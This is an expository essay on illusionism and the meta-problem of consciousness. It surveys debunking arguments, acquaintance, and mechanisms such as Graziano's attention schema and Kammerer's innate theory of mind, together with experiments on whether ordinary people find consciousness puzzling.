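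Kammerer accepts that when someone sincerely says they are in pain, something awful is going on that makes them cry or scream. He denies only that it has the felt quality that introspection represents it as having. Chalmers's argument requires this felt quality to be as obvious as the awful state itself. In a summary that Closer to Truth quotes, Kammerer says that the argument either fails or "is dialectically irrelevant", presumably because illusionists can accept the first premise if it means only that people are in awful states. A realist will doubt that anyone can understand what is awful about a toothache without its felt quality.

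### Acquaintance as a source of certainty

Some realists explain why people can be so certain that they feel pain by appealing to acquaintance, or direct awareness of experience. Chalmers holds that everyone who has a phenomenal property is acquainted with it, so that having a pain is already a way of knowing about it.

Frankish thinks realists need something like this, because no causal process could rule out every possible error. But he objects that the certainty would not carry over to what people think or say. That objection applies here too, because "people sometimes feel pain" is something people think and say.

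In one of the two main realist answers, Chalmers holds that people can form direct phenomenal concepts, which contain the experience they refer to. If so, the thought "I am feeling *this*" could not occur without the feeling, and people could be certain of at least some thoughts about their experience. They could not be equally certain of what they say later, which also depends on memory and word choice, but a person can know that a toothache hurts without telling anyone.

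Others say that acquaintance is knowledge of a thing, not knowledge that something is true. Matt Duncan argues that people therefore know their experiences whatever they believe about them. On this view, false beliefs don't undermine the knowledge, but the knowledge is hard to use in an argument. Chalmers's first premise is that people feel pain, so a defender of Duncan's view still has to explain how knowing a pain justifies believing that premise.

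Anna Giustina tries to explain how such knowledge is possible. She argues that people must be able to attend to an experience before they have a concept of it, or they could never acquire the concept. She calls this ability primitive introspection. It uses no concepts, so it cannot be mistaken if people make introspective mistakes only when they apply the wrong concept.

Beghetto answers that illusionists can reject both steps by saying that people only seem to have this access, and that the concepts needed for the illusion do not come from experience. Kammerer, for example, thinks that people may have an inborn concept of experience. Beghetto also argues that Giustina faces a dilemma. On one understanding of infallibility, illusionism remains a coherent possibility, and on the other, primitive introspection no longer looks like a source of infallible knowledge. There is a tension in the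 idea of primitive introspection, because a process that makes no claims avoids false ones but also cannot give anyone the knowledge that they are in pain.

Beghetto discusses an imagined case from the philosopher Christopher Hill. Members of a student fraternity blindfold a new student, tell him that a knife is about to touch his skin, and touch him with an icicle. He screams. Perhaps he felt cold and mistook it for pain because he expected pain. If so, a belief can distort what people notice in their own experience. But he may just have been frightened, or his fear may have made the icicle really hurt for a moment. Even on the first interpretation, he mistook one feeling for another, which weak illusionists can easily accept. Thinking that one has a feeling when nobody has ever had any feelings would be a much bigger mistake.

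Frankish has further objections to acquaintance, which is supposed to reveal an experience apart from any reaction to it. He thinks people's reactions shape their sense of what an experience is like. It is also hard to see how a physical property could reveal itself to anyone, or to whom. When cognitive scientists say information is available to a person, they mean the brain has made it widely available for controlling thought and action. Acquaintance seems to require a subject who exists before the brain does this. Frankish sees that as a reason to suspect that the idea of such a subject is itself a product of introspection.

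These problems are most serious for materialists who hope that acquaintance gives infallible knowledge. Weak illusionists usually do not hope for this, because they think introspection can be wrong about the nature of experience. They can be confident that they feel pain in the same way that people are confident of other things they have good evidence for. Balog's theory would give them something closer to acquaintance that is still consistent with materialism, since she thinks a pain can be part of a thought about it.

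### Shabasson's charge that realism is incoherent

Shabasson (2024) argues in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* that the incoherent view is the realists'. He says realists generally think of phenomenal consciousness as having two parts, an experience that feels like something and the person's awareness of how it feels. He considers four ways of combining or separating the two and argues that none makes sense.

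| What consciousness consists of | Shabasson's objection |
|---|---|
| Experience, with awareness that could be wrong | The experience makes no difference to what it is like for the person |
| Awareness alone | There is nothing for the awareness to be about |
| Experience alone | Experience that a person is unaware of is not like anything for them |
| Experience, with awareness that cannot be wrong | Nobody could define experience without going in a circle |

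Defenders of acquaintance accept the last combination. If awareness cannot be wrong, anyone who has an experience knows that they have one. Shabasson thinks this knowledge must then be part of the definition of an experience, and he compares this to defining a cow as an animal that Prince Charles knows is a cow. That definition is circular, because to find out whether an animal is a cow, we would have to find out whether Charles knows that it is, which would require first finding out whether it is a cow.

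But something can be true of every member of a kind without being part of its definition. The angles of every triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees, yet we can define a triangle just by its three straight sides. Similarly, whatever makes a state an experience might guarantee that the person having it knows about it. Realists could say this without contradicting themselves, though they would still have to explain the guarantee.

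Shabasson's objection to the first combination affects weak illusionists because they accept that people can be wrong about their experiences. He imagines a chamber that manipulates the occupant's brain for ten minutes. On one setting, she is in excruciating pain, but her awareness presents it as intense pleasure, and she later remembers it that way. On the other, she has intense pleasure that her awareness presents as excruciating pain. Shabasson bets that anyone would choose the first setting. He concludes that what an experience is like for someone depends entirely on their awareness, so the experience itself makes no difference.

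Weak illusionists can reject the thought experiment's assumption that if people can be wrong about their experiences at all, they can be completely wrong about them. They say that introspection makes pain seem simple or non-physical, not that it could make agony seem delightful. If pain is a functional state that makes people want it to stop, nobody could build the chamber that Shabasson describes, because an occupant who enjoyed every minute would not be in pain.

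Materialists cannot give this answer if they identify pain with activity in sensory areas that can occur without anyone being aware of it. Shabasson challenges this view with another example, in which a patient facing knee surgery can choose between an anaesthetic that prevents the pain and one that lets the pain occur but keeps the patient unaware of it. Shabasson thinks the patient has no reason to prefer the first. Materialists can reply that people may feel a pain without introspecting it, in which case the second drug would not stop the suffering unless it also stopped the feeling. They then need to explain what feeling a pain involves, if it is more than the sensory activity and less than introspective awareness.

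## Whether explaining our beliefs about consciousness discredits them

We can ask what makes someone with a toothache certain that it hurts. If neuroscientists could explain why people believe they are conscious without assuming that anyone is, the belief would look less trustworthy. An argument that discredits a belief by explaining its origins is called a debunking argument, and Chalmers thinks the best arguments for illusionism are of this kind.

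### The debunking argument

In outline, Chalmers's version runs:

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they have such an explanation, they are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The case for the first premise is that when someone says "My tooth hurts", neuroscientists could apparently trace the words back to events in the brain without mentioning experience. Their account would apply equally to a zombie, who would say the same thing with the same conviction.

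The second premise relies on a principle that people accept on other topics. Suppose that everyone who reported a flying saucer had really seen a weather balloon, an aircraft or the planet Venus. They would have made the same reports whether or not aliens had ever visited, so the reports would be no evidence of aliens. Frankish gives UFOs and God as examples.

In a related argument from 1975, Sydney Shoemaker claimed that if a being could share all our functional states and beliefs but lack consciousness, we could not know that we are conscious. He took this as a reason to accept functionalism, which rules such beings out.

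In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers held that consciousness is not physical, but also that cognitive scientists should be able to explain everything people say and judge about it. Consciousness therefore seemed irrelevant to explaining his own claims about it, a problem he called the paradox of phenomenal judgement. He acknowledged the force of the debunking argument but did not accept it.

Frankish used the debunking argument in 2016 to support illusionism, but only against people who think consciousness is non-physical. Chalmers's 2018 version is about consciousness in general, though he says it may need some non-reductionist view as a background assumption. About a quarter of the commentaries on his article discussed illusionism and especially debunking arguments, according to a passage quoted in Closer to Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. *Debunking arguments for illusionism about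 consciousness* (Chalmers 2020) replies to these commentaries.

### Comparison with gods and moral truths

Philosophers make similar arguments about religion, mathematics, colour and free will. Korman says in *Debunking arguments* that they all move from a claim about what explains certain mental states to a negative assessment of those states.

Richard Joyce and Sharon Street both start from evolution but reach different conclusions about morality. Joyce argues that people have moral beliefs because of evolutionary pressures, and concludes that these beliefs are not justified. Street argues that if moral truths were objective, our moral beliefs would be unreliable, so we should reject the theory that moral truths are objective.

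Strong illusionists reason about consciousness as Joyce does about morality. Shoemaker's argument is more like Street's, because he keeps the belief that people are conscious and rejects a theory that would make that belief unreliable. Reductive materialists can do the same by arguing that if consciousness were non-physical, people could be right about it only by luck, and that this is a reason to think it is physical.

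The comparison with gods is less close. A sociologist might explain someone's faith by their upbringing, which is not itself a god. But neuroscientists would explain beliefs about consciousness by brain processes, and reductive materialists think that some of these processes *are* conscious experiences. So reductive materialists need not accept that the explanation is independent of consciousness.

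### Whether an unjustified belief is a false one

Even if the argument works, it does not show that nobody is conscious. Maung (2023), in *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, imagines a thirsty traveller in a desert who believes, out of wishful thinking, that there is water ahead. The traveller's belief is unjustified, but it could still be true.

Illusionists can add that people should not believe in something without a good reason, particularly if it would be a large addition to the physical world. This is a reasonable objection to dualism, but it has less force against reductive materialism, because strong illusionists agree that the brain state a materialist calls pain exists.

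### Chalmers's three replies

Chalmers first distinguishes people's beliefs about consciousness from their dispositions to talk and make judgements about it. Scientists might explain the dispositions without mentioning consciousness. But he thinks an experience can be part of a belief about that experience, so an explanation of the belief must include the experience. This reply protects only the belief. If Chalmers's toothache could vanish while his brain carried on as before, he would lose the belief but insist just as firmly that his tooth hurt.

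His second reply is that beliefs about consciousness are not justified by their causes. In 1996 he wrote that "it is having the experiences that justifies the beliefs", and he explains this by acquaintance, the direct awareness of experience. Maung defends a similar answer, granting for the sake of argument that experiences do not cause people's judgements about them. He draws on Brie Gertler's view that when someone thinks "this experience is vivid", the experience is embedded in the thought, so the thought needs no causal link to it.

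However, suppose Maung's traveller can see the water but believes it is there only because they are thirsty. Seeing the water is a good reason for the belief, but it is not why the traveller holds it. People acquainted with experiences that had no effects would seem to be in the same position.

The third reply is that "independent" can mean several things. Chalmers compares beliefs about consciousness with beliefs about tables, which physicists could in principle explain without using the word "table".

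| Kind of independence | What it means | Does it hold for beliefs about tables? |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The explanation does not mention the thing | It can |
| Modal | What the explanation describes could occur without the thing | It can, if the explanation cites only the brain |
| Causal | The thing plays no causal role in what the explanation describes | No |
| Constitutive | The thing neither makes up nor consists of anything in the explanation | No |

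Descriptive and modal independence are not enough to discredit a belief, because people's beliefs about tables can be explained independently of tables in both senses and are still justified. Chalmers thinks the second premise needs something stronger, perhaps both causal and constitutive independence. But an explanation that leaves out the word "consciousness" is only descriptively independent of consciousness, so the argument needs a further reason to think that consciousness has no part in producing the beliefs.

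This is the most useful of the three replies for a materialist, because it does not depend on acquaintance or on a disputed theory of what beliefs contain.

### The coincidence argument

Chalmers admits that some discomfort remains, and he turns it into a second argument. It concerns people's phenomenal intuitions, meaning their dispositions to make judgements and reports about consciousness:

1. Our phenomenal intuitions have an explanation that is independent of consciousness.
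2. If they have such an explanation and are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence that they are correct.
4. So they are not correct.

Chalmers's first two replies do not work against this argument, because it is not about beliefs or justification. Its conclusion, that the intuitions are false, is also stronger than that of the debunking argument, so Maung's point that an unjustified belief may be true does not answer it.

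Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, raised an objection of this kind in 2008 against the view that consciousness exists but has no effects. On that view, a zombie Chalmers would write the same books about consciousness, and they would be wrong about their author. The real Chalmers types the same words for the same physical reasons, so his brain would have reached its conclusions by a process that had nothing to do with consciousness, and it would be a miracle that they were true. Chalmers cites Yudkowsky and a 1998 paper by Latham for coincidence arguments based on modal independence.

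A dualist can answer that laws of nature connect certain brain processes with consciousness, so it is no accident that the two go together. But then it seems lucky that the laws are as they are. With different laws, the same processes might have produced no experience, or pleasure whenever people said they were in pain.

Realizationism leaves less to luck, because it holds that consciousness plays some of the causal role in these processes, but something else might still have played the same role. In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch tries to remove the remaining luck. She argues that anyone who knows how pain feels can see why it makes people try to avoid it. She thinks that if pain has any causal power, we cannot conceive of it making people pursue pain instead, unless they have some other motive.

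She suggests that experiences might similarly make people who attend to them believe that those experiences exist, but she finds this connection less clear than the one between pain and avoidance. She also sees no way to rule out other causes of the belief except by adopting a form of panpsychism on which every causal power is phenomenal.

### The reductive materialist's answer

Reductive materialists can answer both arguments more simply. If pain is a brain state, and that state causes people to believe they are in pain, then pain causes the belief. A neuroscientist who explains the belief by citing the state has cited the pain, just as a physicist who explains a belief about a table by citing its atoms has cited the table. As Balog points out, if experiences and brain processes are the same thing, neither can occur without the other, which supports this answer.

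Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, explains the answer but does not accept it. He considers an identity theory on which experiences are carbon-based brain states. The silicon creatures discussed earlier would then make the same reports without being conscious, so it could seem lucky that we have carbon-based brains.

Like Papineau, Pautz thinks an identity theorist can say that these creatures would know their own states as well as we know ours. He concludes that the theorist should regard the difference between them and us as trivial. It is then no more miraculous that our beliefs concern carbon-based states than that our word "water" refers to H2O.

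This removes the luck, but it also makes consciousness less important than most people think. Someone who thinks having no experiences would be a terrible loss will not accept that the silicon creatures differ from us only trivially. A materialist who identifies experiences with functional states avoids this problem, because the silicon creatures would then be conscious too.

### Pautz's problem about harmony

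Pautz thinks a more serious coincidence arises for anyone who holds that experiences are distinct from physical and functional states, that they give people reasons by their nature, and that all physical effects have sufficient physical causes.

Suppose the taste of rotten meat gives people a reason to stop eating, and the accompanying brain state makes them stop. If the taste and the brain state are distinct, it is surprising that the brain state makes people do what the taste gives them reason to do. Different laws might have paired the taste of rotten meat with the brain state that makes people want more oranges. People would then eat oranges eagerly and call them delicious while experiencing the disgusting taste of rotten meat.

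Pautz argues that some physicalists face this problem too. They hold that experiences are distinct from brain states but that brain states necessarily produce them. Calling the connection necessary does not explain why the two always match.

Identity theorists avoid the problem because they don't have two separate things to match. But Pautz thinks they must also deny that experiences give reasons by their nature, since it is hard to see how a pattern of neural activity could give reasons that way. They would probably say that a pain is bad because people want it to stop, and that a belief about pain is justified because the process that produces it is reliable.

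Pautz rejects this theory because he finds it obvious that some experiences are good or bad by nature. He also thinks we can conceive of something without parts having an experience, even though it could not contain a neural pattern. Type-B materialists can answer this second objection as they answer the zombie argument, by saying that what we can conceive of may not be possible. The first objection is harder to answer because many people share his view that agony would be bad even if no one wanted it to stop.

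He does not think strong illusionists are better off. They have to explain how people could represent themselves as aware of a simple redness if nobody has ever been aware of it. Balog makes a similar complaint, that this would take a miracle. If the illusion of pain by its nature gives people a reason to avoid it, illusionists must also explain why the illusion matches what people do.

### Which brain state causes the belief

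The materialist's answer works only if the state they identify with consciousness helps cause people's beliefs about it. Chalmers tests scientific theories of consciousness against this requirement. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system combines information, which its supporters call phi. Chalmers says it is far from obvious how a high value of phi causes anyone to report that they are conscious. If high phi does not cause such reports, the theory's supporters cannot use the comparison with tables.

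Global workspace theorists hold that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. They do better, because people can plausibly report only information that is available in this way. But Chalmers points out that this does not yet explain why people find consciousness puzzling. So the workspace might explain why someone says that their tooth hurts, and something else might explain why they add that the pain could not be physical.

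### Whether the answer protects enough

People with toothaches may believe that their tooth hurts and that the hurting is too simple to be a brain process. If the pain is in fact a complex pattern of neural activity, that activity causes the first belief, so an explanation of that belief is not independent of the pain.

The activity may also help cause the second belief, that the pain is simple. But the activity isn't simple, so simplicity can't help cause the belief. A complete explanation would show why people hold the belief without implying that it is true. So the debunking argument discredits the second belief, even if it doesn't discredit the first.

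Chalmers describes a narrower debunking argument, on which people's *non-reductionist* beliefs about consciousness are unjustified if those beliefs have a reductionist explanation. He notes that some materialists have tried to debunk dualism without debunking belief in consciousness in general. Weak illusionists can welcome this argument, because they already think that pain's apparent simplicity is misleading.

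Strong illusionists will object that a belief can have a real cause and still be about something that does not exist. People may have accused their neighbours of witchcraft because of traits the neighbours really had, but those traits did not justify believing in witches.

Weak illusionists will answer that the belief that a tooth hurts is more like the belief that a table is solid. People kept that belief after learning that the table's atoms are mostly empty space.

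Evidence that people's reports are reliable does not settle which comparison is better. Doctors can often match reports of toothache to a damaged tooth, and painkillers change what patients report, which suggests that the reports track something real. Strong illusionists accept this, because they think the reports track a quasi-phenomenal property.

Materialists can still object that the debunking argument gives them no reason to become strong illusionists. In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White (2021) argues that each of the main positions on the hard problem can explain why people report that consciousness is puzzling. He thinks we cannot tell which explanation is correct without assuming one of the positions. If he is right, an illusionist who says the explanation is independent of consciousness has assumed that consciousness is not one of the brain processes in that explanation.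 Materialists who say it is one of those processes have also made an assumption, so their answer defends their view but gives no one else a reason to accept it.

Frankish asks what could justify continued confidence in consciousness after scientists have explained away all our intuitions about it. In the abstract that Closer to Truth quotes, he says the answer would probably involve dualism or a "mysterious intrinsic subjectivity". A reductive materialist can reply, without invoking either, that although scientists would have explained away the intuition that pain is non-physical, their explanation of our belief that pain hurts would cite the pain itself.

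That answer requires the two beliefs to be separable. If the ordinary concept of how pain feels is a concept of a simple quality, as Chalmers thinks, they are not, and an argument that discredits one discredits both. If Balog's account of phenomenal concepts is right, a person can believe that a tooth hurts without believing that the feeling is simple, so an argument that discredits the second belief need not discredit the first. Research on introspection might help decide between these views if it could show whether the apparent simplicity is part of the first judgement that something hurts or appears only on reflection.

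## How the appearance of phenomenal consciousness could arise, and what experiments show

When someone says that their toothache could not just be brain activity, that is behaviour, and scientists know in general how to explain behaviour. Chalmers therefore counts the meta-problem, which is to explain why we think consciousness poses a hard problem, as one of the easy problems. Several philosophers and scientists have proposed mechanisms that might solve it, and others have tested whether ordinary people find consciousness puzzling.

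### What needs explaining

Chalmers divides the central problem intuitions into four kinds. People judge that consciousness is hard to explain, that it is non-physical or fundamental, that it gives them knowledge nobody could get from outside, and that it could have been absent or different, as in a zombie or a person who sees red where others see green. Everyday reports such as "my tooth hurts" are not problem intuitions, because they express no puzzlement.

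The illusion problem is the strong illusionist's version of the meta-problem. Frankish called it the "magic problem" until Chalmers suggested the present name. Weak illusionists need to explain only why pain seems to have features that it lacks. Strong illusionists have more to explain, because they think that everyday reports also rest on an illusion if they attribute a felt quality to a toothache.

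Chalmers points out that pains puzzle people in a way that beliefs do not, although introspection doesn't reveal the brain mechanism behind either. He tests each proposed mechanism for the appearance of consciousness by whether it explains this difference. It is not enough to say that the brain models its own states, or that the model leaves out the neurons, because the same could be said of beliefs. He also asks why evolution would have produced the proposed mechanism.

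### Graziano's simplified model of attention

According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, which he calls the attention schema. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, a complicated process in their brain favors information about the tomato at the expense of other information. The model leaves out the competing signals and represents the person as having one simple relation to the tomato, awareness. People draw on this model when they report on their own minds, so they describe an inner awareness with no parts or mechanism.

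Graziano compares awareness with white light. The visual system represents white as a simple colour, so people resisted Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of all the other colours. Graziano's theory predicts that people will resist a mechanical account of awareness for the same reason.

Graziano has written that consciousness "doesn't happen" and is "a mistaken construct", which sounds like strong illusionism. But he rejects the label because he thinks the word "illusion" should be kept for rare malfunctions. Kammerer, in *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, reports that Graziano regards the attention schema as incomplete rather than incorrect. If so, a reductive materialist could accept the whole theory and say that awareness exists and is attention, which the schema describes incompletely.

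Chalmers objects that Graziano says little about why the model would represent awareness as "ethereal" rather than merely omit its physical details. He also doubts that the model represents attention, since people seem to be aware of things they are not attending to. He prefers to say that the brain has a simplified model of perception, or of mental representation in general.

### Humphrey's feedback loops

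Humphrey's theory, set out in *Soul Dust* (2011), begins with a simple animal that reacts to whatever touches its body. Its descendants came to monitor their own reactions to find out what was happening at the skin. Later, the outgoing signals stopped reaching the muscles and fed back into the sensory areas of the brain, forming self-sustaining loops. In Humphrey's view, an animal that monitors this activity gets the impression of something with "extraordinary otherworldly properties".

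This could explain why pains seem mysterious and beliefs do not, since beliefs did not develop from reactions to touch. It is less clear why monitoring an unusual pattern of activity would lead anyone to judge it non-physical rather than just strange.

Humphrey also suggests that the impression is useful because people who are convinced they have something marvellous inside them will try harder to stay alive and protect their children. *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?* objects that evolution could have achieved this more simply, by giving people a strong desire to survive. Humphrey first presented the otherworldly properties as an illusion and later denied that sensations are illusory. He kept the basic mechanism when he changed his view, so the mechanism alone does not determine which description is correct.

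### Schwarz's sensor variables

Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, looks for the source of the puzzle in perception. Suppose an animal looking at a patch of grass receives a pattern of light that could have come from a snake or a snake-like stick. If it left a stick there earlier, it should conclude that it is seeing the stick. Its brain therefore needs a way to register the input without always drawing the same conclusion from it.

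The standard solution in artificial intelligence is to add sensor variables to the system's model of the world. Each stimulus directly sets the values of these variables, whatever the rest of the model contains. Adjustable probabilities then connect the values to ordinary hypotheses, for example about snakes and sticks, so the same input can lead to different conclusions on different occasions.

Nothing in the model identifies a sensor variable with a physical event. Suppose a stimulus involves the release of the chemical glutamate in the animal's nervous system. The animal could receive the stimulus, and so become certain of the sensor variable's value, while remaining unsure whether any glutamate was present. To the animal, each stimulus would seem to reveal a special kind of fact that no physical fact settled. If it learned to talk, it might say that nobody else could know what its experiences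 were like, or that others might see green differently.

Schwarz thinks that human brains use this method, with sensor variables that track the results of early perceptual processing rather than raw signals from the eye. The theory handles the comparison with beliefs well, because sensor variables register perceptual input and beliefs are not input. Unlike theories based on special words or concepts, it also predicts that a creature without language could have the same sense of a special kind of fact. Its weak point is the step from certainty to feeling, because a critic can accept that the system is certain of a value and still ask why that value would seem to hurt.

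Schwarz concludes that experiences do not have the special properties they appear to have, but that people do feel pain. He imagines a community of purely physical agents whose brains work in this way and who say a certain sentence whenever they burn their fingers. Some of them may believe that the sentence describes a basic, non-physical part of reality, but the rules of their language do not require this. When Bob, one of these agents, burns his fingers and says the sentence, he uses it correctly, so Schwarz is inclined to call it true. He thinks "I am feeling pain" works in roughly the same way.

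This looks like weak illusionism, since it accepts that pain is real and rejects only a false picture of it. But Frankish also says that pain is real, and he could accept that Bob has spoken correctly. The two views would differ only if Bob's sentence attributes a felt quality to his state. Schwarz says that what the sentence represents depends on how one understands representation.

### Why illusionism is so hard to believe

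Kammerer argues in *Can you believe it?* that illusionists have neglected to explain why people find illusionism itself so hard to accept. He calls this the illusion meta-problem, and Chalmers calls it the resistance problem.

People who measure the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion readily accept that the lines are equal, even though they still look unequal. People find it harder to accept that their experiences are illusory, and Kammerer's examples suggest that this is not just because they are surer of their experiences than of what they see. He is extremely sure that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine being wrong, for example because he is dreaming. When he tries to suppose that he only seems to be having an experience of a red dress, he cannot form a clear idea of what he is supposing, because seeming to have the experience already looks like having it.

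This is a problem for Graziano's comparison with white light. Before Newton, people may have been sure that white light was pure, but they could easily imagine that it was a mixture. Kammerer also considers a comparison with the eighteenth-century belief that physical space is Euclidean. Nobody then could describe an alternative geometry, so the belief seemed impossible to give up. But people could still vaguely suppose, much as Kant did, that reality in itself was not Euclidean. In the case of conscious experience, even a vague supposition of this kind seems incoherent.

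*How rich is the illusion of consciousness?* makes a similar argument about dualist intuitions. If introspection merely left things out, people who learned this should accept that pain is physical as easily as they accept that a folder icon stands for a complex structure in their computer. They find the claim about pain much harder to accept, so Kammerer concludes that introspection positively misrepresents experience. The argument also challenges materialists, such as Balog, who say that introspection is incomplete but accurate. Balog can answer that a pain, unlike an icon, is part of a person's thought about it.

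One difficulty with Kammerer's conclusion is explaining why evolution would produce a model that attributes to people properties that nothing has ever had. A merely simplified model is easier to explain, because it saves effort.

Weak illusionists face only part of the resistance problem. They have to explain why materialism is hard to believe, but their view doesn't require anyone to deny having experiences.

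### Kammerer's innate theory of mind

*The illusion of conscious experience* presents Kammerer's solution. He suggests that people are born with a system for understanding minds, and that they use it on themselves as well as on others. The system works automatically, and what people learn later does not change it. In simplified form, it treats minds as if four principles were true:

1. Things can appear to people, either correctly or incorrectly.
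2. They appear because of an inner state that the person undergoes, which is an experience.
3. For a thing to appear, the person must be in the inner state that most resembles it, out of all those they could be in.
4. An experience of a thing is the inner state that makes that thing appear.

Suppose Julie seems to see a red rose. According to these principles, she is in the inner state that most resembles a red rose being in front of her. She could be in that state even if no rose were there, so the system allows for ordinary illusions.

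Suppose it appears to Julie that she is having an *experience* of a red rose. She must then be in the inner state that most resembles an experience of a red rose. But nothing resembles a thing as closely as the thing itself, so that state is an experience of a red rose. Anyone who thinks with these principles will therefore find it contradictory that someone could seem to have an experience without having it. The same principles imply that anyone who has an experience will seem to themselves to have it.

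Kammerer thinks the principles are false, because no inner state makes things appear by resembling them. Illusionists can avoid the contradiction by defining "appear" functionally, much as Frankish defines "illusion". The innate system would keep working, so the theory predicts that even convinced illusionists will still have the impression that they are conscious.

This answer to the charge of incoherence is ingenious, but Kammerer offers it only as a possible explanation and gives no direct evidence for it. He notes that people's intuitive physics also contains large errors, and that Aristotle and Epicurus both thought perception involved some likeness between the mind and its objects. An earlier version relied on people's concept of an illusion. Chalmers objected that people also resist the plain statement that nobody has conscious experiences, which does not mention illusions. His objection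 still has some force, because that statement does not mention appearances either.

Kammerer uses the theory to defend strong illusionism, but he acknowledges that it is neutral as an account of people's concepts. A weak illusionist could say that the innate system tracks real experiences but is wrong about how they work.

Programmers can test whether a mechanism of this general kind would produce the right reports. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris built a small program that reasons about its own states, using principles from Chalmers and Kammerer. According to Chalmers, some of its reports are structured like human reports about consciousness, although the program is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious. This suggests that such reports do not require consciousness, but it does not suggest that human reports come about in the same way.

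### Experiments on problem intuitions

All these mechanisms would be at work in nearly everyone, so we would expect problem intuitions to be common. Chalmers assumes that the intuitions are widely shared, or at least have a widely shared basis, but says that experiments could prove him wrong. Irvine replies that researchers should take the opposite possibility just as seriously as a starting point, since there is very little evidence either way.

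In 2018 the psychologists Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked people whether science would someday be able to fully explain various phenomena. The more a phenomenon seemed to involve subjective experience, the less people expected science to explain it fully. But *No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir 2019) points out that the average answer was still on the optimistic side of the scale for the vast majority of items. People can think that experience is harder to explain than digestion without thinking that science could never explain it.

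Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) gave philosophers and non-philosophers the same descriptions of a human and a robot, and asked whether each could see red or feel pain. Both groups said the human could do both. Most philosophers said the robot could do neither, whereas non-philosophers tended to say it could see red but not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people do not have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, which covers both seeing red and feeling pain. Sytsma and Ozdemir extended the study across cultures and also doubt that the concept is widespread. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, calls this the leading interpretation of such experiments.

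Critics answer that "seeing red" can mean detecting red, which a robot with a camera can do. Chalmers adds that people may have concepts of particular experiences, such as pain, without a general concept that covers them all. His point seems right, because someone who has never grouped pains with colours can still wonder how a pain could be a brain process.

Díaz put that question more directly in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* He recruited 58 people online and gave each two short texts. One said that every pain involves activity in a particular brain region, and that the location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. The other said that every sample of water consists of H2O. Participants then rated two statements about each case, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

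| Statement | Average for pain and brain activity | Average for water and H2O |
|---|---|---|
| The first fully explains the properties of the second (brain activity and pain; H2O and water) | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| The second is just the first | 4.33 | 4.59 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. About 80% of participants agreed, at least slightly, with each statement about pain.

The text might have led people to agree, so Díaz ran a second study with 64 people, some of whom read less information or none. The amount of information made no significant difference, and again about four in five accepted the statements about pain. This time, people agreed significantly more with the statements about water than with those about pain. In a further study, he told participants that the relation between pain and brain activity was controversial. Díaz ran four studies in all, and concludes from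 them that problem intuitions are not widespread and that, where they do arise, their causes have nothing to do with the nature of consciousness.

These results count against the idea that nearly everyone finds materialism about pain unbelievable. But the samples were small, and the ratings for water were surprisingly low, since people who knew some chemistry and read "water is just H2O" as a strict identity should have rated it close to 6. Some participants may have taken the statements to mean only that the two things named are closely connected, which a dualist could accept. Others may have a dualist intuition but set it aside because they defer to science, as many materialist philosophers say they do.

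Other evidence suggests that dualist ways of thinking persist even among people who reject dualism. Closer to Truth's *Mind-Body Dualism as Social Signaling* describes Uri Maoz and Liad Mudrik's analysis of research papers and textbooks, which found sentences such as "The brain decides when you will experience pain". This seems to treat the brain and the person as two things, but it may be only a figure of speech, and it concerns the self rather than how pain feels. Chalmers says that most research on intuitive dualism is also about the self, such as whether a person could move to another body, rather than about how experiences feel.

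### What rare or variable intuitions would mean

If most people do not find consciousness puzzling, strong illusionists will find it hard to attribute the puzzle to an inborn feature of introspection. They could instead attribute it to a theory people learn, perhaps from philosophers or religion. *The illusion of conscious experience* distinguishes this view, that belief in phenomenal consciousness is a theoretical mistake, from illusionism proper. People who hold this view still deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, but they would have to explain why the belief seems so much harder to give up than other mistaken theories.

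Strong illusionists can also reply that problem intuitions are not the illusion itself. They call the belief that pain has a felt quality an illusion, and Díaz did not test that belief. Someone who thinks that pain is just brain activity may still hold it.

The same result would mostly help weak illusionists. A person who believes both that pain hurts and that it is brain activity already accepts reductive materialism about pain. If many people can easily believe both, their ordinary concept of pain probably does not rule out its being physical. That would weaken Chalmers's claim that the ordinary concept is of a simple quality that nothing in the brain has. But it would also leave weak illusionists with less of an illusion to explain and bring their view closer to Balog's, on which introspection does not mislead people at all.

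Differences between cultures would make it more likely that language, religion or education contributes to the puzzle, and would fit Papineau's suggestion that dualist thinking has several sources. A universal mechanism could still exist, since culture could strengthen or suppress its effects. Chalmers accepts that a full solution would have to explain both why some people have the intuitions and why others lack them.

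### Whether a solution could decide between the views

Chalmers hopes that a solution to the meta-problem will at least limit the possible answers to the hard problem. White doubts that it will rule out dualism, reductive materialism or strong illusionism, since each can explain people's reports in its own way.

He adds that the three positions have different burdens. Dualists need consciousness to play a part in only some of people's reports, so they can allow that an alien or a future machine might make the same reports without it. Strong illusionists have to say that consciousness plays no part in any report. So even if a purely physical process could produce the reports, human reports might not arise that way.

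White also thinks that Chalmers is unfair to dismiss weak illusionism for leaving the hard problem unsolved. A theory could correctly explain why people are puzzled about consciousness without explaining why a brain state feels like anything, unless we assume from the start that solving the first problem must also solve the second.

Part of Chalmers's hope is still reasonable. He argues that the brain mechanism underlying consciousness should help to produce people's judgements about it. If Schwarz is right about those judgements, for example, a materialist would have reason not to identify pain with activity that has no effect on the sensor variables. White can accept this, because it counts against some versions of reductive materialism but not against the position as a whole.

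If researchers found that no physical mechanism could account for the reports, that would be strong evidence against both forms of materialism. White sets this possibility aside, so his argument applies only if researchers find such a mechanism.

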